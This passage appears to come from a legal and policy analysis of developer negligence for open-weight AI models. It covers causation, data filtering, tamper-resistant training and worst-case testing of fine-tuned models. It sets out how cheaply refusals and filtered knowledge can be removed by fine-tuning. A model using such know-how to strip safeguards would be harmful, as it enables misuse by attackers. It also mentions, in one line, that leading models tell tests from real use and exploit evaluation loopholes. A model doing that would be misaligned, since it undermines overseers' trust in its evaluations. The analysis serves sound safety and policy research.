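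Ramakrishnan also considers a narrower version, which he associates with Weil. It would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help. This would spare the developer in the university example. But under the latest Restatement, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, so courts would find the rule harder to apply as more companies build models with such abilities. A legislature could solve this by writing the rule into a statute.

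Legislators have considered both expanding and limiting developers' liability. States including California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which opposes such measures. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that vary with the level of risk.

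California has also passed a law that stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence. The law does not appear to stop a developer from blaming a person who modified the model.

### No ruling yet on an open-weight release

No court appears to have decided whether publishing a model's weights was negligent. The first major group of American lawsuits over foundation models, which Ramakrishnan lists, concerns hosted chatbots, with defendants such as OpenAI, Character Technologies and xAI.

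In the best-known case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the claims and held that the chatbot was a product. The companies agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had taken reasonable care. The ruling offers little guidance on modification, because Character Technologies ran the chatbot itself.

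Stevens and O'Neil are therefore only analogies. A court in another state would not have to follow either case, and even a California court could find that O'Neil's rule about valves does not fit a model that strangers can retrain.

### Showing that carelessness caused the harm

SB 1047 excluded harms that the developer had neither caused nor "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would most often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it.

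The bill's final text also excluded harm from a model that someone had combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm. For example, if a criminal had used a model only to write the help menu for a hacking program, the model's developer would not have been responsible for the hacking.

Ordinary negligence law is more demanding in one respect, because the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Scholars call this "tortious-aspect causation". If a driver with one broken headlight hits a cyclist at noon, his driving caused the accident but the broken headlight did not.

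Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test for hacking ability and publishes the weights. Somebody strips out the refusals and attacks a water company. The water company has to show that:

- the missing test would have revealed the ability
- the developer would then have withheld the weights, weakened the model or added a safeguard
- that response would have prevented the attack.

A claim against the original developer probably fails if a careful developer would only have added more refusals, because the attacker could have removed those too. The claim is stronger if a careful developer would have withheld the weights.

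Weil argues that causation will often be too hard to prove, because nobody can trace a harmful output through a model's inner workings back to a missing test. He considers this another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat many deserving claims. For instance, when a company fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

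He also cites Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), in which doctors prescribed a woman too high a dose of a drug and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a seaman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages.

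These decisions would help the water company more if the developer had been plainly careless than if it had tested well and made one debatable choice, because judges tend to be most lenient about proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Courts also have less reason to be lenient if the water company cannot show that the attacker used this model.

### What if the attacker could have used another model?

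A developer may be able to show that the attacker had an equally good alternative. If someone else had already published a comparable model, the attacker might have downloaded that one if the developer had withheld its own. The release would then not be a but-for cause of the attack, even if it was careless.

The developer's responsibility depends on how much better the new model was than the best alternative. Suppose groups attempting a certain cyberattack succeed 10 percent of the time with a newly released model. The table shows the developer's responsibility for alternatives of different quality, assuming that any group that could succeed with the alternative could also succeed with the new model.

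| Success rate with the best alternative | Success rate with the new model | Share of successful attacks that needed the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 10 percent | 80 percent |
| 6 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | None |

In a civil case, the plaintiff must normally show that a claim is more likely true than not. When nothing else distinguishes one attack from another, a victim can meet that standard only if the new model more than doubles the chance of success. The victim could meet it when the alternative's success rate was 2 percent, but not when it was 6 percent.

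When the alternative's success rate is 6 percent, the release still causes 4 extra successful attacks for every 100 attempts. A jury could consider those attacks when deciding whether the release was careless, and might well decide that it was. But no individual victim could prove that their attack was one of the extra ones. Calabresi's approach might get such a case to a jury, but a stricter judge could dismiss it.

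SB 1047 might have treated this case differently. Raising an attacker's chance of success from 6 to 10 percent arguably makes a real difference to the attacker's ability, which is a natural meaning of "materially enable". The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often, but not always, use the but-for test. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction before any attack, when there would have been no victim's loss to trace.

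The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information applied only if an ordinary person could get the information from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. A developer could have cited a textbook to show that the information was available elsewhere, but not a competitor's covered model. The developer could still have argued separately that its own release made no difference.

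Open models usually follow leading hosted models after a delay, so the date of a release matters. Ramakrishnan reports that in April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to match the powerful hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model soon, and Chinese open-source models to match them within a year and a half. His forecast concerned one kind of ability, and his company competes with open-weight developers.

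If Clark was right, a company that published the weights of an equally capable model that April could have had the only such open model for up to 18 months. Without that release, an attacker in May would have had to use a weaker open model or get past the safeguards of a hosted one. The victim of an attack in May would have a much better argument about causation than the victim of an identical attack two years later. The first publisher might also have helped competitors catch up, since they can study and build on published weights. A court could then hesitate to let the publisher rely on alternatives that its own release had made possible.

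The argument is also awkward when several developers publish similar models at about the same time. Each can argue that the attacker would have used one of the others, so under a strict but-for test none of them is liable, even if all were careless. Courts make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. But both of those fires reached the house, while the models the attacker didn't use played no part in the harm.

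In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. Open models differ from one another far more than those pills did, and nobody has a reliable count of private copies, so a court would struggle to calculate each developer's share.

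## Which precautions still work after the weights have left the developer's hands?

Extra refusals would probably not have saved the water company in the earlier example. Other precautions are harder to undo, and some take effect before anyone else has a copy of the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews technical safeguards that remain relevant to open weights, leaving out any that users can trivially switch off. It sorts the safeguards into five groups: choosing training data, training a model to resist tampering, testing tampered versions, releasing in stages and tracing models after release. The table adds the precautions the paper leaves out.

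| Precaution | How it works | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
| Monitoring | The developer watches for misuse and suspends accounts | The developer has no accounts to watch |
| Patches | The developer replaces a faulty version | They reach only the people who install them |
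| Refusal training | The model learns to decline dangerous requests | It lasts until someone trains it away |
| Filtering training data | The model never learns from dangerous material | It lasts until someone supplies what is missing |
| Tamper-resistant training | The developer makes harmful fine-tuning slower or less effective | It lasts, but usually not for long under attack |
| Testing tampered versions | The developer measures what an attacker could make of the model | The work is finished, and helps only if the developer acted on the results |
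| Staged release | Small groups get access first | It ends when everyone can download the weights |
| Tracing | A signal in the weights, or a comparison of models, shows where a copy came from | Common modifications can erase the signal |

### Precautions that need continuing control

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that the update encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, in the same way.

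Filters can still be useful after an open release, because many users want them. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published companion models that check requests and answers for safety problems. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, accepts that anyone with the weights can bypass such filters, but still expects them to prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other companies a starting point for their own safety systems.

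A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may accidentally weaken the model's refusals, since even harmless training data can have this effect. A separate filter would be unaffected because the hospital has not retrained it. Publishing a filter with the weights is therefore a sensible precaution against accidental damage, though it does almost nothing against malicious users.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

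Refusal training teaches a model not to give out dangerous information but leaves that information in the model, so someone who removes the refusals can get it. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the information at all. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data before training begins.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

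The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". A small AI classifier could then judge whether each flagged document was about a dangerous subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

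O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about "proxy" knowledge, meaning harmless facts from subjects close to biological weapons. A model could get 46 percent of the original questions right by choosing the longest answer. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

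O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, but it quickly made the comparison safeguards ineffective.

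Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

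This weakness matters less when the passage contains everything the attacker needs, because the attacker could just read it. It may matter more when the attacker needs help combining information from many papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model is worse at such work when it lacks a subject's basics, though human experts search their own fields better than outsiders.

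Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

The experiment is limited evidence about today's leading models. The models it tested were small, had not been trained for conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

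### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers think good training data may be harder to obtain, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. They say 10,000 training steps are enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues emphasise how long the models resisted such training. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second can sound much more reassuring.

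Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and scientists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein.

Filtering had a larger effect on the larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the improvement was almost the same with or without filtering. The protection was uneven, however, because most of the drop in performance on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses.

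The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the largest took only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. The shortage of data that might slow an attacker in *Deep Ignorance* is probably less of an obstacle here, because biologists share protein sequences in public databases.

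In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

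The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned. Restoring the knowledge would not necessarily cost 7,000 times as much, because an attacker starts with a model that already understands language. Rathi and Radford report a smaller, tenfold improvement in resistance to fine-tuning compared with a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and repeatedly adjusted them during training to make them worse at predicting medical text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression can also weaken knowledge the developer wants to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew. If the same holds for large models and dangerous subjects, developers could make tampering much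 more expensive, but tampering that now costs less than $100 would still cost less than $2,000 after a twentyfold increase.

The evidence from a large commercial release is less encouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on those datasets in full. After fine-tuning both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

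Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model can presumably learn a fact from 50 papers almost as well as from 100. But the result does mean that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its training data is weak evidence of care unless the developer also explains what it removed and tests what the model still knows.

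### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers would also like to protect a model after its main training, because starting again with different data is expensive. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, which simulates attacks during further training and adjusts the model so that similar attacks have less effect. They hoped that removing the safeguard would take effort closer to training a new model than to ordinary fine-tuning.

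According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other research groups later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of its own comparison partly because the method was resource-intensive and delicate to use.

TAR's problems are typical of the field. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones last for several hundred training steps. One reason may be that each defence prepares the model for a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can choose any attack. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, because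 those methods had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

The framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes tamper-resistant training as promising but so far hard to make robust. A developer could reasonably use this training as an extra layer of protection. But it would be careless to release a dangerous model relying on the inventors' own test results, because independent tests have often contradicted them.

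In a newer approach, developers try to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training, so that they can cut that part out before publishing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that this would produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a safer one for everybody else. A vaccine laboratory could keep using the complete model, so society would lose less than if the knowledge were withheld from everyone. But researchers have so far demonstrated the approach only on fairly small models.

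### Testing the most dangerous version before release

A developer can test an open-weight model more usefully by modifying it as an attacker would and then measuring what the modified model can do. Many developers test how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but they learn little about an open-weight model this way, because an attacker will modify it before using it.

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. After this training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and lost little general ability.

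OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's term for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models generally.

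On the first question, OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged below that level. In OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. In hacking, it scored below o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints.

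On the second question, the results were closer. The modified model generally did better at biology than the other open models in OpenAI's tests. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned its competitors' models for these tests, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored close to the ordinary version of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

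These tests partly answer Brooks's complaint that SB 1047 would have made developers anticipate what bad actors could do with $10 million. A large company can test some of what those actors might try. Wallace and colleagues did not claim to have covered everything. They had limited training data, used fairly simple supporting software, and did not test whether restoring the filtered documents would make the model more dangerous.

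Smaller developers may not be able to afford a million-dollar simulation, but they can run cheaper attacks and hire outside testers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, testing is becoming harder for everyone because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, to allow for the loss of control. It also recommends basing the depth of testing on how a release compares with models already available. Under this approach, a release that exceeds the best hosted models needs the most thorough testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs much less.

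Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in comparing a new model with existing ones. Each release might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so every developer could call its own contribution small while the total risk kept growing. They therefore recommend also considering how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. A developer that looked only at the difference could conclude that a very dangerous model was safe to publish because a slightly less dangerous one was already available.

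### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives a small group access to the model, often through a hosted service, and widens access as it learns more. Until the weights are released, the developer can still monitor use, correct faults and cancel the release. For example, a security company with early access might discover that the model is much better at breaking into industrial control systems than the developer's tests suggested.

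Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to the framework, the company was concerned that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Selected security partners tested it first under controlled conditions. Z.AI then offered broader access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

That account is favourable to Z.AI, which helped write it, and leaves out what the partners found and whether Z.AI changed the model as a result. It does show that a company can go through several stages and still publish its weights. But an attacker can behave well during the hosted stage or wait for the download, so the earlier stages reveal unexpected abilities and accidental problems more reliably than they reveal an attacker's plans.

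The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is "green" if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and developers can publish its weights. A "yellow" model should have only a staged or restricted release, such as access for approved researchers. A "red" model should not be released until the developer has reassessed it. If a developer discovers after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, the developer can only help others reduce the damage.

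Some engineers hope to keep control of a model even after distributing part or all of it. They could keep some layers on the developer's server, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues do not count these as true open-weight releases, since users cannot run the full model independently. The methods also have practical problems. For example, existing encryption systems of this kind can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models.

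### What developers reported

Casper and colleagues checked what developers had written about their safeguards. They chose the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face as of October 2025 and looked at the most popular model family each had released that year.

| Safeguard | Developers that mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing tampered versions | 1 |
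| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Tracing models after release | 0 |

Only OpenAI reported testing tampered versions of its model, gpt-oss. IBM gave the fullest account of its training data, in a section of the Granite 3.3 documentation. Alibaba and Google each wrote at most three sentences about theirs. DeepSeek's report on R1 and Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. Z.AI's report came out the year before its staged release of GLM-5.3.

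Developers may have taken precautions without writing about them, as Casper and colleagues stress. Some of the six mentions concerned data for later safety training, which protects a model less against tampering than filtering from the start. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how careful each company was, but it shows how little evidence most had published. Whatever the survey implies about the legal standard, a developer with no records would find it harder to convince a jury that it had taken care.

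In future, developers might be able to prove some of their precautions mathematically. Researchers are working on cryptographic methods that would let a company show it had excluded certain data from training without revealing the rest. Producing such a proof for models of the current size would take far too much computing power.

### Which models and harms the precautions help with

The evidence that filtering training data still works after release is strongest for specialised scientific knowledge in language models. Filtering can keep a model from learning a subject, and the effect can survive ordinary fine-tuning and force an attacker to find suitable data. Filtering is also cheap. If a developer spent $100 million on computing power and filtering took the same share as in *Deep Ignorance*, it would cost about $830,000. Leaving aside staff costs and any useful knowledge the filter removed,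 the Hand formula would justify that expense if filtering lowered the probability of a $500 million harm by more than about 0.17 percentage points.

This evidence comes from experiments on models much smaller than the leading ones. Several studies found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But Casper and colleagues warn that larger models might need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example, and that models can sometimes infer dangerous information from harmless documents.

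Filtering the training data of specialised biology models measurably changes the released model but only slightly limits what a capable attacker can do. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes the developers had excluded.

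Hacking is a harder problem because the same knowledge helps people defend computer systems. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Removing everything about software vulnerabilities might make a model useless to the people who repair them. Developers currently have better evidence that they can test what a modified model can do than that any safeguard would reliably stop it from attacking.

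Filtering training data has done little to prevent abusive language or willingness to help with harmful requests. Refusals and companion filters reduce these problems for users who leave them in place. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Developers can remove abusive images from training data, but the filtering experiments described here used language and protein models, so they don't show how well this works for image models.

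For all of these harms, the cost of defeating a safeguard can be a misleading measure of how much it protects the public. According to the framework, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If restoring a dangerous ability costs $80, only the first person has to pay. The largest models offer some natural protection, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive equipment and expertise. But well-funded attackers can afford both, and they are also the least deterred by an extra $80 or even $2,000.

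Filtering training data can reduce some risks at low cost, especially from people who lack data or expertise, but a developer cannot count on it to make a model safe in the hands of a well-equipped group. If tests show that such a group could use the model to cause mass casualties, the dependable precautions are training a less capable model or keeping the weights private.

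## Can a developer know in advance whether its care will be judged reasonable?

Before publishing weights, a developer can find out which safeguards survive fine-tuning and roughly what each one costs, but it cannot easily predict whether a jury, perhaps years later, would call its choices reasonable. This uncertainty was an objection to SB 1047 that had little to do with control over copies, because a developer might be able to take reasonable care and still not know beforehand what that care consists of.

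### The complaints of 2024

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng objected to a draft bill that required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with it. The certificate had to analyse the harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and Ng asked how any team could swear to such an analysis.

Ng also worried that a developer could release a model with safeguards it considered reasonable and still be found at fault. If opinion about AI shifted over the next few years, an aggressive prosecutor could persuade a jury that the safeguards had been inadequate. Ng expected some teams to avoid this risk by not releasing their most advanced work.

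The August amendments addressed perjury but not Brooks's complaint about juries. SC Media quoted Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, who thought "reasonable care" raised new concerns: "Who evaluates this? A government board?" In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether care was reasonable. Eight members of Congress wrote that the bill's requirements were "premature" because nobody had yet agreed on standard security frameworks for AI models.

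Fathom, an AI policy organisation that later sponsored a California bill on independent audits, shares this complaint, though it thinks reasonable care could be an excellent way to govern AI. It objects that courts decide what reasonable care required only after somebody has been injured, and that judges and jurors are not experts. It adds that the technology will have changed so much by the time a case reaches court that other companies may learn very little from the verdict.

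### How an old standard applies to new activities

Defenders of the standard can answer that courts have always applied it to new activities. As Ramakrishnan points out, tort law applies to a new technology automatically, before any legislature has acted. Developers therefore still faced the uncertainty after SB 1047 was defeated, because they already owed reasonable care. The bill would at least have given courts four factors for judging that care.

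Companies that store personal data, for example, must take reasonable care to protect it, and lawsuits over data breaches have made that standard more specific. Fathom lists the failures that plaintiffs rely on, such as having no firewall, ignoring a known weakness, encrypting data badly or telling customers too late. A company setting up a customer database today can learn a good deal from those cases about what a jury would expect.

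But that list grew out of many breaches and lawsuits. Open-weight developers have no comparable list, because no court appears to have decided whether a release was negligent. Courts could build one gradually for harms such as fraud, but the first case over a biological attack would come too late for the people who most needed the guidance.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives developers some idea of what a court would require. A court would expect anyone who builds models, including an unpaid hobbyist, to know what a reasonably careful builder knows, so ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse. It would not expect them to adopt research findings that are not yet established among practitioners.

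A developer can predict the result in some cases from these limits alone. A developer that never checks whether ordinary fine-tuning removes its model's refusals is ignoring something everybody in the field knows. If it leaves out an experimental training method that researchers have tried only on small models, it has probably done nothing wrong. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is a less clear case. The technique is cheap and several developers report choosing data for safety, but the best evidence for it comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, so careful lawyers could disagree about whether a developer in 2026 had to use it.

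### Custom as evidence

When a standard is vague, people look at what others in their position do. Courts accept common practice as evidence of reasonable care but do not treat it as decisive. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Judge Learned Hand decided in 1932.

Two tugs were towing coal barges off the New Jersey coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He agreed that careful people usually do what others in their trade do, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

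A developer that published weights without testing a tampered version could point out that nine of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' survey had reported no such tests. A jury could accept this as a sign that the test was not yet normal practice, or it could decide that the whole industry was behind. The test resembles the radio in one important way, since both are meant to warn of a danger in time to avoid it.

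The comparison with the tug owner is weaker on cost, because a radio was cheap and simulating a well-funded attacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is expensive. Even a jury that would fault a small developer for simulating no attacks at all might not expect it to match OpenAI's effort.

A developer that follows industry custom therefore has a good argument in court but no certainty of winning, while one that does less than its competitors has a serious problem.

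### The case for a professional standard

Doctors and lawyers can be more certain than AI developers that their care will be judged reasonable, because courts generally judge them by the accepted practice of their profession instead of asking a jury what they should have done. A practitioner who follows a minority school of thought has usually taken enough care, even if most colleagues strongly disagree with it.

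Choi argues that this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care. He thinks a single standard would be too hard to work out while practices change quickly and vary so much between companies and uses. Software is a discouraging precedent, because people have tried for years to define reasonable development practices and remain sharply divided.

He sees some grounds for hope about AI because commercial developers are few and use broadly similar methods, so they might agree on standard practices. But early attempts to write standards have been vague. In its AI risk framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology admits a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". If developers cannot agree on how to measure a risk, they will struggle to agree on how much of it is acceptable.

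A customary standard would still allow lawsuits. Experts would have to explain the industry's practices in court, which would make those practices more public. Developers could also be liable for practices so bad that nobody defends them, and Choi suggests compiling a list of these, as some organisations have done for cybersecurity.

For open-weight release, though, the standard has a serious drawback, because it would judge care by what developers do, and most of them have reported doing very little. A developer in 2025 could have predicted how its care would be judged, but only because the standard would have required almost nothing.

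Open-weight developers might also claim to be a separate school of thought. If a court agreed, it would compare them only with one another and never ask whether a careful company would have hosted the model instead of releasing its weights. The court would then settle the most important question about release without examining the risk.

Medicine is also an imperfect analogy because patients can ask about a treatment and refuse it, while the people a modified model might injure have no say in its release. Doctors need years of training and a licence, whereas nobody licenses AI developers. A court has less reason to defer to a profession that has not yet organised itself, especially when strangers bear the risk.

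### Judging a precaution after the disaster

Ng's imaginary jury knows that the harm happened. Jurors are supposed to judge the developer on what it could have known before release, but psychologists have found that people do this badly, because an event seems more predictable once it has occurred. They call this hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements about precautions. One group considered evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood, and decided whether a city should take a precaution to protect a riverside property from flooding. A second group considered parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood had damaged the property, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

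About three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of the second group found it negligent to have skipped the same precaution, and they also gave higher estimates of the flood's likelihood. A third group received a version of the trial designed to reduce the bias, but the changes made no significant difference.

The experiment was about a flood, which is a familiar danger, so it doesn't settle how jurors would judge a case about AI. They might be even less reliable, because they have no experience of ordinary years in which nothing went wrong. Or they might be more forgiving, because they know the technology is hard to predict.

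Hindsight could make a reasonable decision look negligent under the Hand formula. In the invented example of the less dangerous model, suppose the safeguard costs $400,000 and the developer reasonably leaves it out. After a $500 million disaster, a juror thinks the chance of harm must have been 1 in 100. That estimate puts the expected harm at $5 million, which is more than the safeguard would have cost.

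| | Developer's estimate before release | Juror's estimate after the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without the safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of harm with the safeguard | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 |
| Expected loss averted | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Careless to leave it out? | No | Yes |

The developer's conduct is the same in the second column, but the juror has overestimated the risk by a factor of ten, and the formula multiplies the error.

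A developer can partly protect itself by keeping dated records of what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release the weights. These would show the jury how the risk looked at the time. Clear standards published before the harm would help more, because the harm could not change what they required. This is one of the better arguments for Choi's proposal.

Ng also feared that opinion about AI would change between the release and the trial. The law has a clearer answer to this problem than to hindsight bias. The test is what a careful person would have done in the same situation, so a safeguard that became standard in 2029 is not evidence that a developer was careless in 2026.

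### The incentive not to investigate

Records can also count against a developer. If a company finds that its model can help sabotage a water supply and publishes the weights anyway, a plaintiff can show the jury test results that wouldn't exist if the company had never run the test. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

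In negligence cases, courts consider what a developer should have known as well as what it did know. A developer that skips a standard test of a model's biological capabilities cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know what the model could do, because skipping the test was careless.

The limit works poorly for dangers that nobody yet tests for. These new and poorly understood risks most need investigation, but they are also the ones for which a developer can most easily excuse its ignorance. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model has an unusual ability to interfere with hospital equipment, and no other developer has looked for this ability. If the company investigates and confirms the suspicion, it may have to weaken the model or cancel the release. If it does nothing, it can later truthfully tell a jury that nobody in the industry ran such tests.

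A company may have less incentive to look for faults in its model after an open release. If it hosted the model, it could fix the faults it found, but once it has published the weights, it can only partly remedy them, and finding one would create an embarrassing document.

Ramakrishnan proposes a change that would reduce the advantage of having no documents. In product cases, courts already let some plaintiffs reach a jury by showing that a product malfunctioned in a way that suggests a defect. He would extend this to negligence. If a model behaved much as a criminal would, or was plainly less safe than people were entitled to expect, the injured person could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness.

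This would help someone harmed by a model's own misbehaviour, but it seems less useful against an open-weight developer whose model did what a criminal had retrained it to do. Ramakrishnan does not expect changes in tort law to solve the problem. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate their risks before anyone is hurt.

### Does uncertainty deter open release?

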